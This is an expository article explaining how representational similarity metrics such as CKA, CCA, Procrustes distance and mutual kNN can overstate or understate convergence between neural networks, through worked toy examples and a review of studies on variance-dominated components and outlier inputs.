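# How Representational Similarity Metrics Can Show Convergence That Is Not There

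## What the similarity metrics measure and how a score becomes a claim of convergence

Each layer of a neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a list of numbers, one for each of the layer's units. This list is the layer's representation of the input. Representational similarity metrics are formulas that take two networks' representations of the same inputs and return one number for how alike the representations are. Researchers use these numbers to study what networks learn, to choose a pretrained network for a new task and to compare artificial networks with brain recordings, as Gröger and colleagues note in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026).

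Researchers also use these scores to argue that networks have learned the same thing. They conclude this when two networks that started from different random weights, or learned from different data, get a high score, or when scores within a family of networks rise as the networks grow. Whether the conclusion follows depends on two things the score alone doesn't show: which differences the formula ignores and what two unrelated networks would have scored.

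### Two hypotheses that lean on the scores

The natural abstraction hypothesis comes from the alignment researcher John Wentworth. It starts from the idea that most of the detail in a physical system has no effect far away. Predicting how a tank of gas will push on a piston requires its temperature, pressure and volume, but not the position of every molecule. *Natural Abstractions*, a long review of the hypothesis, divides it into the claim that such small summaries exist for most of the world and the claim that many different cognitive systems learn to use them. Wentworth adds that most human concepts are summaries of this kind. In the discussion under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he grants that a prehistoric tribe on an equatorial island may never form the concept of snow. But he claims that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, so if two minds both have an intuitive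 notion of snow, their notions will either be the same or differ by more than an arbitrarily small amount.

Similarity scores are used to test the claim about learners. That claim concerns the internals of many different systems, which have to be compared directly because two systems can behave alike for different internal reasons. Even a successful comparison would not settle the claim about the world. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay that proposes a weaker alternative, points out that similar learners under similar pressures may agree because of those pressures, much as sharks and dolphins came to share a body shape.

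*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes a related but more specific prediction. It proposes that networks are coming to share one "statistical model of reality" in their internal representations, even when they differ in training objective, data and modality (the kind of data, such as images or text). Quanta Magazine (2026) retold the claim for general readers through Plato's allegory of the cave, with AI models as the prisoners and streams of data as the shadows on the wall. Huh and colleagues expect convergence because a network that must do many tasks has fewer adequate representations to choose from, larger networks are more likely to reach the best one, and deep networks lean towards simple solutions. They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world in which every kind of observation preserves all the information about the underlying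 events. In that world, certain learners end up with the same table of similarities between events, up to a constant, whether they learn from pictures or text.

The hypothesis is already stated in terms of tables of similarities, so a metric that compares such tables is the natural way to test it. Huh and colleagues reported that better language models agree more with vision models, with a top score of 0.16 out of a possible 1. They left open whether that score reflects strong alignment plus noise or poor alignment with most of the difference left unexplained.

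Both hypotheses matter to people who work on AI safety because a machine that shares human concepts should be easier to instruct and check. The essay *An Ontology of Representations* finds the same optimism about both hypotheses and disputes the reasoning behind it.

### From activations to a table of similarities

Suppose a researcher feeds n inputs to a network and records the activations of a layer with d units, where d is the layer's width. These activations form a matrix X with n rows and d columns. Each row is the representation of one input, and each column holds one unit's activations across all inputs. A second network, given the same inputs in the same order, produces a matrix Y, usually with a different width.

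Two preparatory steps recur in nearly every metric. Centring subtracts from each column its own mean, so that a constant offset in a unit's activity no longer counts. The Gram matrix then collects the inner products between the representations of every pair of inputs:

$$K = XX^\top, \qquad K_{ij} = \langle x_i, x_j\rangle .$$

An entry in the table is large and positive when two inputs have long representations that point in the same direction, and negative when they point in opposite directions. For n inputs, the table has n rows and n columns whatever the layer's width, so it can be used to compare a layer of 64 units with one of 4,096.

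A representation also has principal components. The first is the direction along which the n inputs vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. Each component corresponds to an eigenvalue λ and an eigenvector u of the centred Gram matrix. λ is proportional to the variance along the component, and u lists the positions of the n inputs along it, scaled to unit length.

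Four photographs are enough to show how the metrics differ: a bright cat, a dark cat, a bright dog and a dark dog. Network A has two units. The first gives +3 for cats and −3 for dogs, and the second gives +1 for bright pictures and −1 for dark ones. Network B uses the same two features but swaps their sizes, with ±1 for the animal and ±3 for the brightness. Plotted by their activations, the photographs form the corners of a 6-by-2 rectangle in each network, but the long side separates cats from dogs in A and bright from dark in B. The activations in either network are enough to identify both the animal and the brightness without error. The standard metrics give very different answers about whether the two networks have learned the same representation.

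### The metrics one by one

**Centred kernel alignment (CKA)** is the cosine between two centred Gram matrices, each treated as one long list of numbers. With K and L as the Gram matrices of the centred X and Y,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle K,L\rangle_F}{\|K\|_F\,\|L\|_F}=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

The numerator ⟨K, L⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds them up, and the norm ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. The second form sums the squared inner products between every unit of one network and every unit of the other, which shows that comparing the networks input by input is the same as comparing them unit by unit. This version is linear CKA, and other versions replace the inner product with a different similarity function.

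For the photographs, the bright cat's row is (10, 8, −8, −10) in the Gram matrix of A and (10, −8, 8, −10) in that of B. The other rows of each matrix hold the same numbers in a different order. In each row, the products of matching entries from the two matrices sum to 72, and the squares of either matrix's entries sum to 328, so CKA is 72/328, or about 0.22.

**Canonical correlation analysis (CCA)** finds the weighted sum of X's units and the weighted sum of Y's units that correlate most strongly across the inputs. Their correlation is ρ₁. It then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, whose correlation is ρ₂, and continues until there are as many pairs as units in the narrower layer. The score is the mean of the ρ's or of their squares. A and B get the maximum score of 1 because the weights can rescale any unit.

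Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, set the two formulas side by side in terms of principal components. Write λ and u for the components of X, μ and v for those of Y, and d for the smaller width. Then

$$\text{mean squared CCA}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i,j}\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2,\qquad
\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}} .$$

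CCA and CKA both add up the squared overlaps between components of the two representations. CCA weights every component equally, while CKA weights each overlap by the variance of both components.

Two variants of CCA are meant to give weak, noisy directions less influence than strong ones. SVCCA (singular vector CCA) drops the weakest principal components, usually keeping enough to explain 99 percent of the variance, and then runs CCA on the rest. PWCCA (projection-weighted CCA) keeps all the components but replaces the mean of the ρ's with a weighted mean. The weight of ρᵢ is the sum, over the units of X, of the absolute inner product between each unit's activations and the i-th canonical variable (the weighted sum of units that produced ρᵢ). In the example, PWCCA gives 1 because every ρ is 1. SVCCA also gives 1 at the usual threshold, but at 85 percent it keeps only the animal in A and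 only the brightness in B, and the score drops to 0.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced **representational similarity analysis (RSA)** in neuroscience. For each network, it builds a table of dissimilarities between all pairs of inputs, then correlates the distinct entries of one table with the matching entries of the other. The user chooses the dissimilarity measure and the type of correlation. A reader could easily overlook these choices, but they can change even the sign of the score. With Euclidean distances, A and B get −0.38 under Pearson correlation, which uses the distances themselves, and +0.5 under Spearman correlation, which uses only their ranks.

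**Procrustes distance** rotates or reflects one cloud of points until it fits the other as closely as it can and measures the remaining error,

$$\min_{Q}\ \|XQ-Y\|_F \quad\text{subject to}\quad Q^\top Q = I .$$

A distance of zero means a perfect fit. If both matrices are first scaled to unit norm, the maximum distance is √2, about 1.41, and the distance between A and B is 0.89. A and B both place the photographs at the corners of the same rectangle, but no rotation lines up every photograph in A with the same photograph in B.

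**Mutual kNN** discards distances altogether and keeps only the neighbours. For every input i it finds the k nearest other inputs in each network and takes the shared fraction:

$$m_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N^X_k(i)\cap N^Y_k(i)|}{k}.$$

The bright cat's nearest neighbour is the dark cat in A and the bright dog in B. The other three photographs also have different nearest neighbours in A and B, so the score is 0 with k = 1. With k = 2, the score is 1.

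### What each metric ignores

A metric is invariant to a transformation if applying that transformation to a representation does not change the score. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) treat invariance as central in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of more than thirty similarity measures. A researcher first decides which transformations produce an equivalent representation, and then needs a metric that is invariant to exactly those. In the table, "yes" means that the score does not change, and "rotation" includes reflection.

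| Metric | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map | Any change that keeps neighbour order | Score for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | yes | yes | yes | no | 1 |
| SVCCA | yes | yes | only if the same components survive the cut | no | 1 (99% threshold), 0 (85%) |
| PWCCA | no | yes | no | no | 1 |
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | no | no | 0.22 |
| RSA | yes with Euclidean distance, no with correlation across units | yes | no | only with Spearman, and only if the order of all pairwise distances survives | −0.38 (Pearson), 0.5 (Spearman) |
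| Procrustes distance | yes | only after normalising | no | no | 0.89 apart |
| Mutual kNN | yes | yes | no | yes | 0 (k = 1), 1 (k = 2) |

A metric that ignores rotation can miss meaningful differences, even though the numbering of units is arbitrary and a rotation preserves every distance. Klabunde and colleagues mention word embeddings whose axes have a fixed meaning, such as a scale from "bright" to "dark", which a rotation would destroy.

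The main dispute is over whether a similarity metric should ignore invertible linear maps. The argument for ignoring them is that the next layer of the network can undo them. If the activations are multiplied by an invertible matrix A and the next layer's weights by the inverse of A, the output does not change. Kornblith and colleagues answered that training does not treat the two versions alike. Gradient descent learns fastest along high-variance directions, and networks that start from different random weights end up with similar large principal components, so the scale of a direction carries information that CCA discards. They also proved that a metric with this invariance fails in wide layers. If a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, and the inputs' representations are linearly independent, then some invertible map carries that representation onto any other of the same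 kind, so the metric must give all of them the same score.

Choosing a metric therefore means choosing what counts as "the same", and that choice can determine whether a trend appears at all. Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found a very weak trend of alignment, even between models of one modality. They switched to mutual kNN because they considered CKA too strict, since the exact similarity between an orange and Bill Gates may not matter. This is reasonable, but it changes the hypothesis from "networks agree on the distances between things" to "networks agree on which things are close". *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) describes the Platonic claim as convergence to one shared representation "up to some transform", so whether the claim holds depends on which transforms are allowed. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026)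 counts the universality of representations among the field's promising regularities, but warns that the apparent convergence depends crucially on the comparison metric.

### The experiment that made CKA standard

In 2019 there was no good way to tell which metric was right, because nobody knew the true similarity of any two networks. Kornblith and colleagues proposed a test where one can guess the answer in advance. If two networks have the same architecture and differ only in their random seed, the fourth layer of one should resemble the fourth layer of the other more than it resembles any other layer.

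They trained ten small convolutional networks to classify images from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. For each layer of each network, they picked the most similar layer in every other network and counted how often it was the corresponding one. They left out the final layer, leaving nine candidates, so random guessing would be right about 11 percent of the time. They repeated the test on ten Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, trained to translate English into German. They recorded the Transformers' activations at four points within each sublayer, which is why those results are given as ranges.

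| Metric | Correct matches, convolutional networks (%) | Correct matches, Transformers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean | 1.4 | 85.3–94.9 |
| CCA, mean of squares | 10.6 | 87.8–95.3 |
| SVCCA, mean | 9.9 | 75.9–89.5 |
| SVCCA, mean of squares | 15.1 | 84.7–90.8 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 87.0–96.1 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6–95.6 |

CKA became known for its results in the convolutional network column. The CCA variants do about as well as guessing there, and plain mean CCA does far worse, which suggests that something other than correspondence systematically led it to the wrong layer. The Transformer column got less attention. Every metric passes on Transformers, and linear CKA trails the CCA variants at some recording points. Transformer layers all have the same width, while the layers of the convolutional networks do not, so part of CKA's lead on convolutional networks is probably due to CCA working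 badly when widths are unequal.

Layer matching also tests only whether a metric, whichever one is used, ranks nine candidate layers correctly. A metric could rank them perfectly while giving 0.95 to the right layer and 0.94 to the wrong ones, or while giving 0.3 to networks that share everything important. Convergence claims need more than a correct ranking, because they depend on the level of a score or on its rise from small networks to large ones. Kornblith and colleagues themselves made such a claim when they reported that wider networks learn more similar representations, with CKA approaching 1 as width increases.

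*Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing* (2021) tested more strictly whether a metric responds to changes that affect what a network can do, and only to those. CCA failed because the noise from random seeds was larger than the differences between distant layers. CKA failed in the opposite way, by missing changes that harmed performance. CKA is still commonly used. *RL's Razor* (2025), on why reinforcement learning makes models forget less than other training does, for example, defines it by the 2019 formula.

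### Similar geometry, similar information, similar computation

"The networks learned the same representation" can mean at least three things, and a similarity score bears on them very unequally.

Convergence can mean that two networks have similar geometry, so inputs that lie close together in one also lie close together in the other. CKA, RSA, Procrustes distance and mutual kNN measure this similarity only for the inputs the researcher used, and each defines closeness differently.

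Convergence can mean that two networks hold the same information. Networks A and B hold exactly the same information, but their CKA is 0.22. Kornblith and colleagues rejected mutual information, the standard measure of shared information, because it is unaffected by any invertible change. In a network whose layers are all invertible, any two layers share all their information, so the measure cannot tell them apart. A useful claim about information has to specify how that information is extracted. In practice, researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, on the representation and see what it can recover.

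The Platonic hypothesis concerns a model of reality, so it also requires an account of what the information in a network is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that metrics built on covariance cannot provide this because of what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose an internal state occurs for horses and also for cows at dusk. Its correlations fit the content "horse", with some errors, just as well as the content "horse or cow at dusk", with none. Even if the state occurs for exactly the same inputs in two networks, that does not determine which content it has.

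Finally, the phrase can mean that the networks compute the same thing and would respond alike to new inputs. Klabunde and colleagues call this functional similarity and distinguish it strictly from representational similarity. In one of their examples, two classifiers always disagree, with one answering "dog" with full confidence wherever the other answers "cat", and the reverse. Any metric that ignores the order of the units counts their outputs as identical, because swapping two columns turns one table into the other. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a less artificial case, in which language models represent a problem similarly but reason about it differently. Model stitching, which connects the early layers of one network to the late layers of another, is an attempt to test function directly.

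According to Klabunde and colleagues, only one inference between behavioral and representational similarity holds with any generality: if two networks behave differently, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole gap. A metric that gives such a pair high scores at every layer fails to detect the difference. Convergence claims need an inference in the opposite direction.

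## How a few high-variance directions decide the score

CKA weights the overlaps between two representations by variance, so one or two high-variance directions can almost entirely determine the score, even in layers with hundreds of units.

### Why the largest components dominate CKA

The centred Gram matrices K and L are sums of their principal components, each multiplied by its eigenvalue:

$$K=\sum_i \lambda_i\,u_iu_i^\top,\qquad L=\sum_j \mu_j\,v_jv_j^\top .$$

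For one component from each network, leaving the eigenvalues aside, the numerator of CKA is the squared inner product ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩². Both vectors have unit length and mean zero, so this number is the squared correlation, across the inputs, between the two components. Components within one network are at right angles to each other, so the norm of K is the square root of the sum of its squared eigenvalues. CKA is therefore a weighted sum over all pairs of components:

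$$\mathrm{CKA}=\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2,\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{\lambda_i\,\mu_j}{\sqrt{\sum_k\lambda_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k\mu_k^2}} .$$

If both components in a pair had ten times the variance, the pair would count a hundred times as much relative to the others.

As the first component's share of the variance approaches 1 in both networks, w₁₁ approaches 1 and every other weight approaches 0. CKA then tends to ⟨u₁, v₁⟩², the squared cosine between the two first components, however many units the layers have. CKA is already close to this limit when the first component in each network holds half of the variance and fifty equal components divide the other half, because w₁₁ is then 0.25 / (0.25 + 50 × 0.01²), or 0.98.

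Now take two networks with ten orthogonal directions each. One direction has variance 10, and the networks share it exactly. The other nine have variance 1 each, and none of the nine in one network correlates with any direction in the other. Only the shared direction contributes to the numerator, so

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{10\times 10}{10^2+9\times 1^2}=\frac{100}{109}\approx 0.92,\qquad \text{mean squared CCA}=\frac{1}{10}=0.10 .$$

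Whether 0.92 or 0.10 better describes the networks' similarity depends on what the nine small directions do, which we can't tell from their variances. If they are noise left over from the random starting weights, the networks agree on everything they have learned, and 0.10 badly understates their similarity. But each small direction might instead hold a distinction that later layers use, such as whether an animal faces the camera. The networks would then agree on only one distinction in ten, and 0.92 would overstate their similarity just as badly. The next layer can read a direction of variance 1 as well as one of variance 10 by using weights about three times as large.

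The example also shows how CKA can rise without any new agreement. Only the variance of the shared direction changes across the table.

| Variance of the shared direction | Its share of all variance | Mean squared CCA | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 53% | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| 30 | 77% | 0.10 | 0.99 |

In this example, the networks share one direction in ten at every size, but CKA climbs from 0.50 to 0.99 as the networks get larger. A researcher who saw that increase might well report convergence.

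### How much a network can lose before CKA registers it

The example doesn't show whether small components matter in trained networks. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, examined this mainly on the language model BERT. They compared linear CKA, Procrustes distance, PWCCA and the two plain CCA averages. They called a metric sensitive if it responds to changes that matter, and specific if it doesn't respond to other changes.

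To test specificity, Ding and colleagues assumed that changing the random seed matters little. They took five pairs of BERT models with 12 layers of 768 units, where the two models in each pair differed only in seed, and measured the distance from every layer of one model to every layer of both. PWCCA failed the test because its distance between layer 7 of one model and layer 7 of the other was larger than its distance between layer 7 and any other layer of the same model. CKA passed, with the two seventh layers closer to each other than layer 7 was to layer 4 or layer 10 of the same model. Procrustes distance also passed, but less clearly, because layers of the same model had to be four or five apart before they were further from each other than matching layers from different seeds. Ding and colleagues suggest that random seeds mostly add noise to unimportant components, and that CCA gives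 those components too much weight.

To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components from a layer, starting with the smallest, and compared what remained with the original. They counted a deletion as detectable once the distance exceeded the metric's average distance between models with different seeds. They also trained a linear probe to classify sentences as positive or negative in sentiment. With all components in BERT's last layer, the probe was right 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

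PWCCA detected the deletion once about 55 percent of the components were gone, when probe accuracy had dropped to 75 percent. Procrustes distance detected it at about 85 percent, when accuracy was 70 percent, and CKA at 97 percent, when accuracy was 63 percent. The paper's introduction says CKA misses changes in all but the top 10 components, though deleting 97 percent of 768 leaves about 23. With either number, a layer that had lost most of its usable information about sentiment was, by CKA, no more different from the original than the same layer in a retrained model.

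### Metrics against what the networks can do

Both tests depend on intuitions about which changes matter. To measure this instead, Ding and colleagues collected sets of representations that vary in some respect, such as layer depth or random seed, and chose a functional measure, such as probe accuracy. They used the representation with the highest accuracy as the reference. For every other representation, they computed its distance from the reference under the metric and its difference in accuracy, then calculated the rank correlation between the two. A correlation of 1 would mean that the metric orders the representations exactly as the accuracy gap does. They did not expect any metric to reach 1, because a single functional measure captures only part of how networks differ.

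They used two kinds of functional measure. One was how accurately probes could recover the sentiment of a sentence, whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI), or the class of an image from another dataset. The other was out-of-distribution accuracy, which tests how the whole network performs on data unlike its training data. For language, they tested this on HANS, whose sentence pairs mislead models that rely on shared words, and on two stress tests built around antonyms and numbers. For vision, they used images with 19 kinds of corruption. Together, the benchmarks contain 30,480 examples.

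| What varies | Functional measure | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer depth, BERT | Probe: question answering | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and layer depth, BERT | Probe: sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components, BERT | Probe: sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed, BERT | HANS | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, BERT | Antonym stress test | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
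| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, BERT | Numerical stress test | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Seed and layer depth, image network | Probe: CIFAR-100 | 0.49 | 0.51 | – |
| Seed and layer depth, image network | Probe: house numbers | 0.36 | 0.37 | – |
| Seed, image network | Corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

The PWCCA column has gaps because the image layers had more units than there were inputs, which rules the metric out.

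CKA does best when the representations come from different depths and differ a lot. It does worse than other metrics when the differences lie in the smaller components. Procrustes distance is rarely the best by much, but it is close to the best metric on nearly every row. No metric is very useful on the antonym, numerical and corruption tests. Ding and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the failures on the language tests: accuracy varied less there than on HANS, and pretraining and fine-tuning seeds changed together.

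The HANS row also undermines the assumption behind the specificity test. All 100 models in that row started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in their fine-tuning seed. They performed similarly on ordinary test data, but their HANS accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60 percent. A metric that is sensitive to the seed is therefore sometimes detecting a real difference in behavior, so part of PWCCA's apparent fault was useful.

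CKA's correlation with generalisation on HANS drops sharply late in the network, which its average does not show. In the layer-by-layer results in the appendix to *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, CKA's correlations at layers 6 and 7 were 0.64 and 0.66, slightly higher than the other metrics'. At layer 12, the layer closest to the output, CKA fell to 0.19, compared with 0.47 for Procrustes distance, 0.57 for PWCCA and 0.61 for plain mean CCA, which ignores variance altogether.

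A difference in accuracy is a coarse standard, since two networks can be right equally often and still make different mistakes. *ReSi* (2024), a later benchmark of similarity measures, also describes comparing the networks' predictions directly, for instance by the divergence between their output probabilities, which is a finer standard. Another test it describes does not use predictions as the standard. Researchers build groups of models to be alike within a group and different across groups, then check whether a metric tells the groups apart.

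### Raising the score directly

Ding and colleagues started from trained networks and damaged them. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) instead optimized synthetic data to get a high score. Their targets were recordings from five experiments on monkeys, covering tasks such as reaching for an object or judging moving dots. For each target, they generated Gaussian noise of the same shape and adjusted it by gradient ascent on a similarity score until the score was close to its maximum of 1. During the optimization, they checked how well the synthetic data captured each principal component of the recordings, and whether a simple classifier could decode the task variables from the synthetic data.

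The largest component always appeared first in the synthetic data. With CKA, smaller components appeared only when the score was already very high. With angular Procrustes, a version of Procrustes distance rescaled so that 1 means a perfect match, they appeared much earlier. A two-component example shows why. Suppose the target's second component has a tenth of the variance of its first. Synthetic data containing only the first component has a CKA of 0.995 with the target, so adding the second can raise the score by at most 0.005. The angular Procrustes score for the same data is about 0.8, which leaves much more room for improvement.

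In one dataset, monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of dots, and the recordings contain information about which. Synthetic data optimised for CKA scored close to 1 without encoding this information as well as the recordings did. Linear regression without regularisation or cross-validation had the same problem. There was also no common threshold for a good score. Synthetic data needed an angular Procrustes score above 0.5 on one dataset and above 0.8 on another to encode 90 percent of the task information. Within a single dataset, the required score ranged from under 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure.

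These results could have been a peculiarity of brain recordings or of the optimiser. Cloos and colleagues addressed the recordings by replacing them with random numbers that had the same variance along each component, and the components appeared at nearly the same scores as before. They acknowledge that the order of learning partly reflects how gradient-based optimisation behaves. But they also derived the effect without any optimisation. If one replaces component k of a dataset with random noise of equal variance, the similarity between the original and the altered version is approximately

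$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx 1-\frac{\lambda_k^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},\qquad \mathrm{NBS}\approx 1-\frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_i\lambda_i}.$$

Normalised Bures similarity (NBS) is the cosine of the angular Procrustes distance. When a component is scrambled, the loss in CKA grows with the square of the component's variance, while the loss in NBS grows in proportion to the variance. In the ten-direction example, scrambling one of the nine low-variance directions leaves CKA at 0.99 and NBS at 0.95. Scrambling all nine leaves CKA at 0.92 but lowers NBS to 0.53, the share of the variance left intact. Angular Procrustes is even more sensitive to small changes because the arccosine that turns NBS into an angle is steep near a perfect match. Scrambling one low-variance direction lowers it from 1 to 0.79.

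Cloos and colleagues also optimised pairs of scores together to see which combinations are possible. On the dataset they used for this, a high angular Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, but not vice versa.

Synthetic data of this kind proves that a high CKA can coexist with missing information, but not how often that happens in networks that weren't optimised for the score. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, came closer to practice. They took a working image classifier and trained it further to change the CKA between its layers while keeping its outputs. Its accuracy was 85.9 percent at the start, 85.5 percent after they raised the scores between all layers, and 85.4 percent after they lowered them all. In the version with high scores, training had moved part of one class far away from everything else along a single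 direction in the last hidden layer, although the objective didn't specify this change.

### The opposite error: noise that hides a match

The same weighting can give a low score to networks that share nearly all their directions. If the networks in the ten-direction example instead share the nine small directions and differ in the large one, mean squared CCA is 0.90, but CKA is 9/109, or 0.08.

CKA can be low even when one network's representation contains everything in the other's. Suppose network A has nine directions of variance 1, and network B has the same nine plus one direction of pure noise with variance 10. The CKA between them is only 0.29. If the noise has variance 100, it is 0.03.

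Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked out a general version of this because it threatened their method. They wanted to train networks to solve a task in new ways by penalising similarity to an existing solution. With CKA as the penalty, a network could keep the old solution and simply add irrelevant activity in its spare dimensions. To model this, they gave two networks the same k-dimensional representation of n inputs and filled the remaining units of one network with independent noise. When there are many noisy units, their Gram matrix approaches a multiple of the identity matrix, so every input looks about equally unlike every other. As the noise grows, it swamps the shared part, and CKA falls to

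$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{\sum_i\lambda_i}{\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}} ,$$

where the λ's belong to the clean network. With ten shared dimensions and 1,000 inputs, the score cannot exceed about 0.1. Yet a linear regression from the noisy network to the clean one still predicts the clean one perfectly. Qian and Pehlevan therefore used regression in that direction as their penalty.

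A systematic shift in the data can also distort the score. Davari and colleagues generated two clusters of 10,000 points each in 1,000 dimensions and moved one cluster along a random direction. The points within each cluster kept their relative positions, and the clusters stayed apart, but CKA between the original and shifted versions soon fell below 0.2. The shift would not affect a later layer whose weights were at right angles to the direction of movement. A few extreme inputs can create a dominant direction in the same way, and Davari and colleagues cite earlier work that traced the "block structure" of near-identical layers in large networks to such inputs.

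A low CKA is therefore weak evidence against convergence. A CKA that rises with network size is also ambiguous, because larger networks may carry less irrelevant variance, which can raise the score even if smaller networks already shared the same structure.

### The case for weighting by variance

Supporters of CKA can reply that large components deserve their weight. Besides their argument from how training works, Kornblith and colleagues pointed out that the distances between inputs depend mainly on the large components, and that these distances are useful in practice, for example in style transfer, which redraws one image in the style of another. CCA, by contrast, would give the same score to a pair of networks that match only in their largest components as to a pair that match only in their smallest.

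The same authors examined which directions two image classifiers trained from different seeds share. The agreement was concentrated in the largest components and covered far fewer dimensions than the layer had. In the 64-unit layer before the output, it covered about ten, the number of classes in the training data. This fits the defence, because a classifier's main job is to separate the classes. It also limits what a high score in that layer can show, since the networks may agree only on the labels they were both given.

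The deletion test of Ding and colleagues partly supports the defence. With only the 3 percent of components that remained when CKA first registered a change, the probe still beat guessing by 13 percentage points, down from 30 before the deletion. That is a lot for so few directions, but the probe lost the other 17 points while CKA stayed below its threshold. The depth benchmarks also favour CKA, which tracked probe accuracy slightly better than the other metrics there.

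The HANS results are harder to reconcile with the defence. Those models started from the same pretrained model and were nearly equally accurate on familiar data, but they handled unfamiliar sentences differently. CKA in the last layer barely tracked that difference, while metrics that give more weight to low-variance directions tracked it much better. Variance measures how strongly a feature shows up in the activations for a particular set of inputs, and easy features can account for most of it even when the network also relies on harder ones. High-variance directions are often important, but the tests contradict the claim that the rest can safely be ignored.

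We can expect two capable networks trained on similar data to agree on the broadest distinctions, so a convergence claim usually needs to show that they also agree on the finer ones. Cloos and colleagues recommend working out how many components a synthetic dataset must capture to reach a given score before interpreting that score. A quicker check is to delete the first component from both networks and compute CKA again. In the ten-direction example, this lowers the score from 0.92 to 0.

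## How a few unusual inputs decide the score

A high-variance direction can come from a handful of inputs, or even a single one, whose representations are far longer than the rest, rather than from a feature that runs through the whole dataset. Two networks can therefore get a high CKA because both give the same input an unusually long representation, even if they have nothing else in common. The score can also be low when the networks differ only in how they represent such an input.

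### What one long vector does to a Gram matrix

The entries of a Gram matrix grow with the lengths of the representations. CKA multiplies entries together, so on the diagonal, where each input is compared with itself, the input's length counts to the fourth power.

Take 1,000 inputs and two networks with ten features each. Every feature has mean zero and variance one, and the features of one network have nothing to do with those of the other. An ordinary input has a norm (length) of about 3.2, the square root of ten. Now move one input to norm R in both networks. With n inputs and d features,

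$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{R^4+nd^2}{R^4+2nR^2+n^2d+nd^2}.$$

The R⁴ term comes from the outlier's own diagonal entry, and the 2nR² term comes from its inner products with the other inputs. The remaining terms come from the ordinary inputs. Centring barely changes the result.

The first column of scores below follows from this formula. The other two columns show the reverse error, for networks that represent every ordinary input identically.

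| Norm of the outlier | Unrelated networks, same outlier in both | Identical networks, outlier in one only | Identical networks, a different outlier in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 (ordinary) | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| 98 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 149 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

At R = 98, the outlier's representation is 31 times as long as an ordinary input's and accounts for about half of the variance in each network. The unrelated networks score 0.76 because both give the same one input in a thousand an unusually long representation. The direction of that representation can differ between the networks, because its inner product with itself is R² wherever it points. The first principal component of each network therefore has one large value, at the outlier, and values near zero everywhere else, so the two components match almost perfectly.

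### Blocks of near-identical layers

Inputs like this have been found for ordinary image classifiers. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) trained residual networks, in which groups of layers add their output to their input, and drew heat maps of the CKA between every pair of layers. In wide or deep networks, a long run of layers had nearly identical representations by this measure. The run appears on the map as a bright square, which they called the block structure. The block structure depended on the network's size relative to the training data, since narrower networks also developed it when trained on fewer images.

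Within a block, one principal component explained most of the variance and stayed almost the same across layers. When Nguyen and colleagues removed that component and recomputed CKA, the block nearly vanished.

Two years later, the same team found the source in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022). They looked at where each test image fell along the dominant component. Most images had small values, but a few had values orders of magnitude larger than the median. In one 164-layer network, these dominant images all had blue backgrounds. In another that differed only in its random seed, they had white backgrounds. In networks trained on tissue scans, the dominant images also shared simple patterns, such as clear pink backgrounds or large dark spots. To check whether the colour itself was responsible, the team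 filled each image with the colour of its top-left pixel. The first network responded even more strongly to solid blue than to the original photographs, and much less to solid white.

They then left the dominant images out of the CKA calculation without retraining anything. Removing the top 10 percent eliminated the block in all three training runs they examined of the 164-layer network, and in one run removing the top 1 percent was enough.

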